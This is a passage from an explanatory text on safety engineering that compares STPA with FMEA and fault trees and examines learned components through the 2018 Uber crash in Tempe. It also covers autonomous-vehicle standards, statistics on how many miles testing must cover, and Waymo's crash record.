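> A touchdown signal that occurs above 40 meters must not contribute to the decision to stop the engines, even if the software makes that decision later. (Prevents UCA-2, H-1 and L-1.)

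Unlike the original requirement, this version explicitly rules out storing a false signal and acting on it later. Testers can check it by sending a brief touchdown signal at 1,500 meters, withdrawing it, and confirming that the engines still run below 40 meters.

The bracketed references would also have helped when engineers copied the requirements into the software specification and left out one sentence. Anyone checking the specification against the list of unsafe control actions would have found no requirement in the specification to prevent UCA-2. As with the scenarios, the references help only if someone checks them.

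Programmers could satisfy the constraint by clearing the stored signal on every pass, starting to read the sensors only at 40 meters, or requiring the radar to confirm a landing. They then have to check that their solution does not cause one of the other unsafe control actions. For example, a system designed to avoid registering a false landing may fail to register a real one, as happened to a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. Designers had locked its thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, so that they could not open in flight. When the aircraft landed softly in a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not respond and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened and increased engine power to stop faster. Instead, the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

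### What the older methods leave out

An FMEA of the lander could have included a row for a leg sensor that signals touchdown too early. But an analyst who assumed that everything else worked would have written that the early signal had no effect, because the software was supposed to ignore the sensors above 40 meters. A fault tree could have included the early signal and the engine shutdown as events, but it would not normally show what state the software had recorded between them or why that record was wrong. Leveson complains that many fault trees contain useless and misleading boxes labeled "Software Fails". An STPA scenario describes the command, the lander's true state, the state the software recorded and the reason the two states differ, and it leads to a constraint that programmers can follow.

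STPA can also begin earlier than an FMEA, because it needs only one controller, one control action and one controlled process rather than a list of parts. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage.

A control structure shows who or what can send commands and receive information, but usually not where parts are located, so an analyst could easily miss that a fire might spread from one cabinet to the next.

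### No probabilities

The most important omission from the results is probability. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method and do not ask analysts to estimate how likely a scenario is. Analysts can rank scenarios by how serious the losses are, but all four of the lander's unsafe control actions lead to the same loss, so UCA-2, which was almost certain to happen, ranks no higher than UCA-4, which may have been impossible.

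This makes it hard to choose between designs that reduce one danger and increase another. Suppose each of the lander's leg sensors has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real touchdown. Tests after the loss suggested a chance of about one half that unfolding a leg would register as a touchdown. If the legs behave independently and the software stores false signals as it did on the real lander, the number of legs that have to signal makes a large difference:

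| Legs that must signal touchdown | Software misses a real landing | Software stops the engines too early |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in a million | 88 per cent |
| Any two | 3 in 10,000 | 50 per cent |
| All three | 3 in 100 | 13 per cent |

STPA identifies both dangers, but an engineer needs numbers like these to weigh them. Here they also show that no voting rule is good enough, so the software has to discard the false signals, as the constraint requires. Once it does, accepting a signal from any one leg is again the best of the three rules.

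Regulators and customers may also require a numerical limit on how often a failure occurs. The handbook quotes an aviation example that requires total loss of wheel braking during landing or an aborted takeoff to occur on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. Leveson argues that nobody can ensure this once software controls the brakes. That may be too strong, since 6 million simulated landings without a failure would support the figure with 95 per cent confidence, provided that they matched real landings closely enough. Ten test rigs, each simulating one landing a minute, would need a little over a year. Her objection is much stronger for the handbook's other example, undetected braking of one wheel during takeoff, because the limit is 5 in a billion and the same rigs would need more than a century.

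Leveson considers the lack of probabilities an advantage. She argues that anyone who knew enough about a software flaw to estimate how often it would cause an accident could correct it. In every investigation of a software-related accident that she took part in or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to show that the accident could not happen.

She also points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which bases decisions only on verifiable facts and bans predicted probabilities. Before the program began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years it lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines, when at the old rate it would have lost about 18. This is good evidence that engineers can achieve safety without forecasting failure rates. It is weaker evidence against using forecasts, because SUBSAFE also imposed strict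 requirements for design, materials and inspection, and nobody ran the same program with probabilities added.

Engineers can use both kinds of method on one project. For a scenario that ends in a stuck fuel valve, they can look up a failure rate and put it into a fault tree. For the scenario where the software stores a false signal, they have no rate to look up, but they can write the constraint and test whether the software meets it.

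## Evidence for and objections to system-theoretic hazard analysis

Supporters of STPA claim that it finds hazards FMEA and fault trees miss, especially those that involve software or the way parts interact. Analyzing the lander today can't test this claim, because any analyst already knows how it was probably lost. In a better test, several analysts would apply different methods to the same design documents without being told of any known fault. Researchers have run a few small studies along these lines.

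### Comparisons by STPA's developers

The early comparisons favored STPA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) summarize several in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and compared the results with the fault trees that engineers had used to certify it. They reported that STPA found every cause in the fault trees and others in the software and system design. Fleming and colleagues studied a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean and found 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analyses. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) mention a similar result from Leveson's own team for an aircraft's wheel brakes in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*.

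Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped develop STPA also carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Another problem is that in all three cases the older analysis already existed when the STPA team started. A second analysis of a design often finds something new whatever the method, so the 19 extra requirements would be easier to interpret if we knew how many a second conventional analysis would have added.

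### Nine reports from 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran their experiment at the University of Stuttgart with 21 students, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group analyzed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and they did not know the experiment's hypotheses.

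There was no hidden fault to find. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the software safety requirements in each group's report and sorted them into types, such as those concerning missing inputs or wrong outputs. The averages were:

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
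| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent. They would add up to more if two methods had produced the same requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two groups produced the same requirement or, more plausibly, the total includes duplicates. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists but do not show how much the lists overlapped.

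The difference between STPA and FMEA was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but there were only three reports per method. The types came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may favor her method, STPA, and a student in the research group was developing software tools for it. The researchers did not test whether a longer list would make a train door safer.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner considered STPA less efficient because it took longest. But by our calculation, the STPA groups reported a larger share of the requirements per minute, about 10 per cent more than the FMEA groups and 45 per cent more than the fault tree groups. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with more time. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

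### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not react. Sulaman had analyzed the system with STPA in an earlier study. Beer then did an FMEA from the same documents without reviewing Sulaman's results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same time.

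Sulaman listed 22 hazards using STPA, and Beer listed 21 using FMEA. Their published diagram shows 13 hazards in common, 9 found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA. In the table behind it, however, two of Sulaman's hazards each correspond to two of Beer's, so 11 of Sulaman's hazards have a counterpart in the FMEA and 11 have none. Counted this way, the two lists together contain 30 different hazards, of which 22 were found with STPA and 19 with FMEA.

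Each analyst missed something important. Only Sulaman found that the car might brake for no reason, and only Beer found that manual braking might fail to take over from automatic braking. No other entry in Beer's FMEA had a higher risk priority number (RPN) than that failure. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results and found almost the same number of software hazards. STPA produced more detailed causes, which the researchers attributed to its prompts, such as "provided" and "not provided".

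The results only slightly support the claim that STPA is better at finding interactions. Five of Sulaman's hazards involved interactions between components, and Beer found three of them with FMEA. The advantage is only two hazards, and matching the entries differently could change it. Sulaman first compared the lists, and Beer added one match when he reviewed the comparison.

Each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the person. Beer, who applied FMEA, cited 20 years of industry experience, while Sulaman, who applied STPA, had five years of research experience. STPA might have done better with an analyst as experienced as Beer, or FMEA worse with a less experienced one.

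The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists use a similar calculation to count animals that they catch, mark and release. Beer found half of the hazards on Sulaman's list. If he also found half of all the hazards in the system, his 19 imply a total of 38, so neither analyst found 8 of them:

N ≈ (22 × 19) / 11 = 38

This estimate assumes that a hazard found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. The true total is higher than estimated if some hazards are hard for everyone to find, just as some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle, and lower if each method is good at finding what the other misses. Either way, agreement between two analysts is weak evidence that their lists are complete.

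### Google's experience

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from a conference of the computing association USENIX (2025). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites Falzone and Thomas's account of a pilot on the reliability of Google's services. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. Falzone and Thomas judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it at the start.

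The number of incidents a method would have prevented is a better measure of its value than the number of hazards it finds. But the estimate is a judgement made in hindsight, and Thomas teaches the method, so he may be biased towards it. The analysis would have prevented the incidents only if Google's engineers had picked out the relevant scenarios, taken them seriously and corrected them in time.

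Google's engineers describe one outage in a December 2024 USENIX article. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service may use. An automatic program, the quota rightsizer, lowers a service's limit if the service consistently uses less. In STPA terms, lowering the limit below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. The rightsizer got its usage figures from a complicated calculation that combined several data sources. If that calculation gave too low a figure, the rightsizer would cut the limit, as it was designed to do.

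This happened to a critical service in 2021. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone that a reduction was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage. The engineers had paid close attention to the algorithm that set the limits but much less to the data it received. They report finding the same imbalance as they apply STPA to more systems.

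As in the loss of the lander, the program responded correctly to wrong information. The case also illustrates how STPA directs attention to feedback. However, the article does not make clear whether anyone identified the scenario before the outage, so the case is weak evidence that STPA would have predicted it. Google's engineers also report finding hundreds of scenarios in other systems before they caused outages. Some of those might never have led to an outage, and the article does not compare them with what Google's earlier reviews would have found.

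### Ranking the results and knowing when to stop

STPA's results are hard to rank because they don't include probabilities, and Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA lacks the ranking step found in FMEA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* replies that expert judgement may be the best available guide when there is little data and the possible harm is severe.

FMEA's ranking is not always useful. Beer rated an attack that impersonates one of the car's measuring devices at the highest severity, 5, but gave it a low likelihood, so its risk priority number (RPN) was only 15 out of 125. Sulaman and colleagues call the RPN misleading in such cases. The lack of a ranking in system-theoretic analysis matters more for parts such as valves, whose failure rates engineers have measured.

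STPA can also produce very long lists. Sulaman and colleagues rated the search for causes as hard partly because it turned up so many. Fleming and colleagues suggest pursuing a cause only until someone can design an effective countermeasure. For example, if the lander's software discards every touchdown signal from above 40 meters, nobody has to work out every reason a sensor might send one.

That rule limits how far an analyst pursues each scenario, but it cannot show that the list of scenarios is complete. An FMEA has a more obvious stopping point, which is when the table has rows for every part. But a complete table can omit the accident, as the one for the nursing-home bath did.

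### Skill and cost

STPA's results also depend on the analyst's skill. Google began training its staff in 2021 with a class of 40, and found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. An analyst who leaves a command out of the control structure will not ask when that command is dangerous.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) discusses an audit of a government project whose STPA fell short. It warns that a long spreadsheet is not enough and that analysts should highlight the most relevant findings for the people who must act on them. For projects where a mistake would have serious consequences, it recommends certified practitioners, a written plan and a formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer. These safeguards are sensible, but having them implies that following the four steps does not guarantee a good analysis.

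The older methods also depend on the analyst's skill. Students who drew the fault tree for the pressure tank tended to miss the relay, the part most likely to make the tank burst. To find out whether STPA depends more on skill than FMEA does, researchers would have to get several teams to apply each method to the same system, then compare the lists from teams that used the same method. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the study of the braking system did this.

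Estimates of how long STPA takes vary widely. In Google's pilot, two people worked part-time for five months, while its engineers now say an analysis takes weeks. Thomas and Young report that the US Air Force applied STPA in one to two weeks before flight tests of an aircraft flown by AI. These figures exclude most of the training, and the systems differ too much for a direct comparison. A few weeks of analysis costs much less than a major outage or a lost aircraft, so it is worth doing if it finds something engineers would otherwise have missed.

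### Could experts find the same things with older methods?

Beer's FMEA found half of Sulaman's hazards and eight others, which suggests that an experienced analyst can find many such hazards. The *Fault Tree Handbook* also notes that the pressure tank's timer monitored the wrong thing.

But the fault tree did not require the analysts to ask whether the timer had the right information, whereas STPA requires them to ask what feedback each controller receives. An expert may ask anyway. On a large project, where many analysts are not experts and even the experts are short of time, a procedure that includes the question should help. This advantage is plausible, but the experiments so far are too small to measure it.

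HAZOP (hazard and operability study) already uses similar prompts. A team of about five or six people goes through a design and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to ask how each part of the process could deviate from what the designers intended. STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action serve much the same purpose for commands. The main difference is that a HAZOP team starts from the design's intention and looks for departures from it, so the team may accept an intention that is itself dangerous, such as leaving all the controls alone during an alarm at the English chemical reactor. A good team would probably question that instruction, but STPA makes questioning it an explicit part of the analysis.

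VTT reviewed HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA for nuclear control systems in 2014. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organization for electricity companies, compared the same four methods and one other for digital controls in nuclear plants. EPRI concluded that no single method in its current form could deal with all the hazards of such systems, and it recommended combining two existing methods instead of inventing another.

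### Combining STPA with fault trees

Sandia National Laboratories worked with EPRI on a procedure that uses STPA with fault trees. STPA identifies the dangerous commands, and the fault tree shows how those commands combine with failures of physical parts.

For the nursing-home bath, an analyst using STPA would list "the program keeps the outlet open while the water is above 45 °C" as an unsafe control action. While looking for its causes, the analyst would find that the mixing valve and the interlock depend on the same stored temperature. The analyst would then add the programming error to the fault tree, and the calculated risk would rise from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000.

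That figure still depends on a guess about how often the error occurs. But the fault tree can also show which design would make the guess matter less. Suppose engineers replace the program's interlock with a separate thermostat that fails in 1 bath in 1,000. The programming error can now scald someone only if the thermostat has failed too:

(1/10,000 + 1/100,000) × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1 in 10 million

Even if the error were ten times as common as the analyst had guessed, the risk would be only 2 in 10 million, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for a shared program. An engineer can therefore choose the separate thermostat without knowing the program's exact failure probability. STPA alone would have identified the shared temperature but not the size of the benefit. A fault tree would have shown the benefit only if someone had thought to include the error.

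FMEA comes later, once designers have chosen the parts, and can cover details that a control structure leaves out, such as what happens when the insulation on the bath's pump breaks down. The braking system study supports using both methods, since the two lists together were about a third longer than the STPA list alone.

### Standards and guides

STPA now appears in several official documents, mostly as an addition to existing methods. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives aviation safety experts guidance on STPA.

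The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored an evaluation of STPA. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) lists participants from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and ICAO. The evaluation included people with no obvious stake in STPA, but Thomas helped write the report, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). The report states that it is not FAA policy.

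Aircraft makers have a more specific guide, AIR6913, from the engineering society SAE. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, explains that it is only for companies that already use ARP4761 or ARP4754, the standard processes for assessing and developing civil aircraft. The guide presents STPA as a supplement to these processes, so manufacturers still carry out the usual analyses. In 2025, SAE also issued J3307, a standard for using STPA in any industry.

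German car makers have moved away from relying on FMEA alone for software. Their industry association, VDA (2025), notes in a December 2025 guide that engineers still usually analyze risk with methods designed mainly for hardware, and that FMEA has methodological limits for software. The guide helps them choose among several methods. Its worked examples include a HAZOP of an app that opens car doors and, for a wireless software update, an event tree, which traces the possible consequences of one event.

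In defence, the Air Force used STPA for its flight tests, but one project does not show that the method is generally required. The aircraft's AI pilot was also harder to analyse than the lander's touchdown code, where engineers could find the missing reset by reading the program.

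## Specifying and testing a learned component

A learned component gets its behavior from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include an AI pilot and the part of a self-driving car that detects people on the road. Engineers train such components because nobody knows how to write the rules by hand.

Most learned components are neural networks, which are programs that combine their input with millions of stored numbers, called weights, by multiplying and adding. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training program runs the network on these images, measures how far its answers are from the marks, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers stop adjusting the weights and copy them into every car.

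With fixed weights, the detector gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Its mistakes are therefore design faults, present in every copy from the start. But an engineer can't find them by reading the program, whereas reading the Therac-25's code could have revealed its faulty counter.

### Marked images in place of a specification

The bath program has to close the outlet if the water is hotter than 45 °C, and a tester with a thermometer can check whether it does. The requirement "brake for pedestrians" is much harder to make precise, because someone would have to state which arrangements of pixels show pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas or half hidden behind a van.

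The marked images take the place of that statement, but they give the right answer only for themselves. A gray image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms, so even ten million marked images cover almost none of the possibilities. Two networks can match every mark and still give different answers for the next image from the road. Anyone who compared the lander's two specifications could have seen that a sentence was missing, but a lack of images of people pushing bicycles is hard to notice unless someone has first listed what the collection should contain.

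Tracing requirements becomes less useful too. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, developers link each requirement to the code that fulfills it. With a learned component, they can link "detect pedestrians at night" to a set of night-time images, but not to particular weights, because a large share of the weights contributes to every answer. An analyst who works backward from a hazard, as Leveson and Harvey's method requires, soon reaches millions of multiplications that have no individual meaning.

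This also makes repairs harder to check. Engineers corrected the lander's program with one line and could see what the line changed. A developer whose detector misses people with bicycles adds images of them and trains the network again, which can change all the weights. The new network may detect people with bicycles but start missing people with umbrellas, so test results from the old network may not hold for the new one.

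Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, is of very little use for judging how well a network has been tested. The network's code is mostly one loop of multiplications with few decisions, so processing a single photograph of an empty road can run nearly every line. Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's internal units respond during testing. Full coverage is harder to reach by this measure, but tests could activate every unit without including a person pushing a bicycle.

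An analyst can still write FMEA rows for a learned component, although several columns become harder to fill in:

| | Relay | Bath program | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Sticks open or closed | Water too hot, too cold or too late | Misses a person, reports one who is not there, or keeps changing its answer |
| Cause to look for | Worn or welded contacts | A wrong line of code | Missing or misleading training images, often impossible to pin down |
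| Source of the occurrence score | Failure records | Tests with realistic inputs | Tests with realistic inputs, valid for particular streets |
| Remedy | Replace the relay | Correct the line | Train again and repeat the tests |

The effects column is as easy to fill in as before. A car that fails to detect a person may hit them whatever the cause of the failure, so an analyst can design protection without knowing that cause. Uber's engineers had the opportunity to do this for the test car that killed a woman in 2018.

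### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018 it was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to intervene in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

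| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Standing still, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
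| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions. The label supplied a typical goal. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to follow that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost its record of the woman's movement as she crossed the road.

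The system never labeled her as a pedestrian. That label alone would not have led it to predict that she would cross, because it did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it had tracked their movement while their label stayed the same.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system registered an emergency, which its designers had defined as a situation that called for braking beyond set limits. By design, it did not brake for the next second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

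After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

### The detector and the rules around it

The changing labels are the kind of mistake to expect from a learned component. The rules that made this mistake fatal were ordinary design decisions, which an engineer could have read and questioned without knowing anything about neural networks.

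The system's label for the woman 2.5 seconds before impact, "bicycle", was good enough to save her. The car was then about 48 meters away and moving at about 20 meters per second. Uber's limits let it brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, after 1.4 seconds of build-up, so it could have stopped in about 42 meters. It kept going because the system predicted that the bicycle would follow its lane, and had discarded the earlier positions that showed otherwise.

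At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 meters from the woman. If it had started braking immediately and increased the braking force at the permitted rate, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. At the faster rate that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. By this estimate, the one-second delay did less harm than the rule that discarded her positions and the limit on how quickly braking force could increase.

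Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British research center Thatcham also drove a standard car of the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

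The operator was the only remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

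Uber had reason to expect distraction. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. In late 2017 it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People pay less attention when they seldom have to intervene, so designers can count on the operator less as the system becomes more reliable. A fault tree that treats "system misses a person" and "operator misses a person" as independent therefore underestimates the risk.

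Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber removed the delay, kept objects' earlier positions when their labels changed, and added crossing the road to pedestrians' possible goals. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. But that software had both a better detector and better rules, so the simulation can't show how much each contributed.

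An advantage of the new rules is that they don't depend on finding every kind of person the detector might miss. An analyst using STPA would state the unsafe control action as "the system does not brake when someone is about to enter the car's path". The label does not appear in this statement, so the analyst would have reason to ask why braking depended on it so much.

### Standards for hazards without a malfunction

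The car's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, deals with hazards from malfunctions, so it offers limited help with such a crash. Four newer documents are meant to cover what the standard leaves out.

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from causes such as an incomplete specification or the limits of a sensor or algorithm. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous situations by changing the design, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. A person crossing away from a crosswalk was a known situation in Tempe. Uber trained its operators to expect it but had not given the car a rule for it.

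ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in production vehicles. It uses the term "output insufficiency" for an AI component's output that is not good enough for its purpose, such as a wrong label. It concentrates on machine learning and recommends safety-related properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster and with less consensus than a full standard. On 10 February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision (stage 90.92). The 2024 edition was the first, so the industry is still working out what the document should contain.

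UL 4600, an American standard, calls for developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets no test for the car to pass. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." The standard first appeared in April 2020, and its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026. The third edition extended the scope to trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 assumes that no human supervises the driving, so a developer's safety case cannot rely on an attentive operator.

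The fourth document is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It goes through the development of a learned component in six stages, each of which has to supply evidence for the safety case:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the safety requirements that the system places on it.
2. Translate these into requirements that someone can test, such as a maximum distance at which the detector must recognize a pedestrian.
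3. State what the training and test data must contain, and check that they do.
4. Train the component and justify the choices made.
5. Verify it with data that the developers did not use for training.
6. Integrate it into the system and check that it still meets its requirements there.

The third stage comes closest to replacing the missing specification. A team could require images of people pushing bicycles, at night and away from crosswalks, and a reviewer could count them. But the team still has to think of bicycles, just as the author of a fault tree has to think of each event. AMLAS also takes the component's requirements from an analysis of the whole system. If the rule about discarded positions is still in place after that analysis, the car can be dangerous even when the component passes all six stages.

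A developer can't learn from these documents how many images are enough or how often the trained component will be wrong. Like the standards for conventional software, they mostly set criteria for the development work and leave reviewers to judge the resulting component, so the error rate has to be measured by testing.

### Deriving 275 million miles

Rare failures are as much a problem for testing learned components as for testing conventional software. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

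The rule for software tests carries over, with miles in place of tests. If each mile has the same small probability F of a death, about 3/F miles without one support a rate below F with 95 per cent confidence. For any confidence level C, the exact number of miles n follows from R = 1 − F, the probability of driving one mile without a death:

Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 / 100,000,000, n ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

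The figure only applies if nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes much longer. The relative uncertainty of a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x at 95 per cent confidence, so 20 per cent precision requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

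Ordinary testing can prove little about death rates. Uber's cars had driven their 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles in total. Even if no operator had ever needed to intervene, that record could only have shown that the death rate was below 1 per 187,000 miles, a limit about 490 times the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not do enough test driving before selling their cars to prove them safe with regard to deaths. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

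### What Waymo's record can support

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has since approached the distance in that calculation by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts implied by its published reductions are:

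| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

The comparison for serious injuries is strong even though it rests on three crashes. If a fleet's expected number of such crashes were more than about eight, it would have three or fewer less than 5 per cent of the time. So if the human figure of 58 is right, Waymo's rate is at least 85 per cent lower, with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo publishes these results itself, but it has to report its crashes to a federal regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

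The human figures are less certain than Waymo's. Police never hear about many crashes between human drivers, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury category. In the other categories, the human rate is probably too low, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing average driving with Waymo's prevents injuries, but sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat.

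The record cannot yet support a separate claim about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The national rate would also be a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. The national rate also counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once in the national rate and twice under Waymo's method.

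The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and snow because its cities get hardly any. Quartz (2026) also points out that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance.

Kalra and Paddock were right that the miles would not come from testing before release. Waymo collected most of them in service, after deciding from simulations, tests and a safety case that its cars were safe enough. It describes the crash record as a check on that decision.

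### When the test conditions differ from the use

Ladkin and Littlewood's condition for relying on past operation, that inputs must occur as often in the new use as in the old one, applies to learned components as well. When the inputs in use differ in kind or frequency from those in training or testing, engineers speak of distribution shift. The component's overall error rate is an average over kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind is:

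p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is the share of each kind and p is its error rate. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 ordinary pedestrians but 1 in 20 people pushing bicycles. If only 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in the test city pushes a bicycle, the overall error rate is about 1.05 in 10,000, close to the rate for ordinary pedestrians. In a university town where 1 in 100 does, the same detector's error rate is about 6 in 10,000, nearly six times what the test accurately measured in the first city.

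Waymo's own figures show that performance in one city does not predict performance in another very well. In San Francisco, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The same reduction in Los Angeles would have meant 0.25 such crashes per million miles, but the actual rate was 0.86, about three and a half times as high. That was still 65 per cent below the human rate there, but a component with a smaller safety margin could have turned out worse than a human driver if the forecast had been wrong by as much.

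Updating the component raises the same question. Waymo's totals combine every version of its hardware and software since the service began. If a new version's risk is unknown, miles driven by earlier versions are only indirect evidence about it. By the formula above, a version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it causes serious injuries at a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so a version might reach that total within weeks, though it would be carrying passengers in the meantime. Showing that it causes fewer deaths would take far longer than most software versions stay in service.

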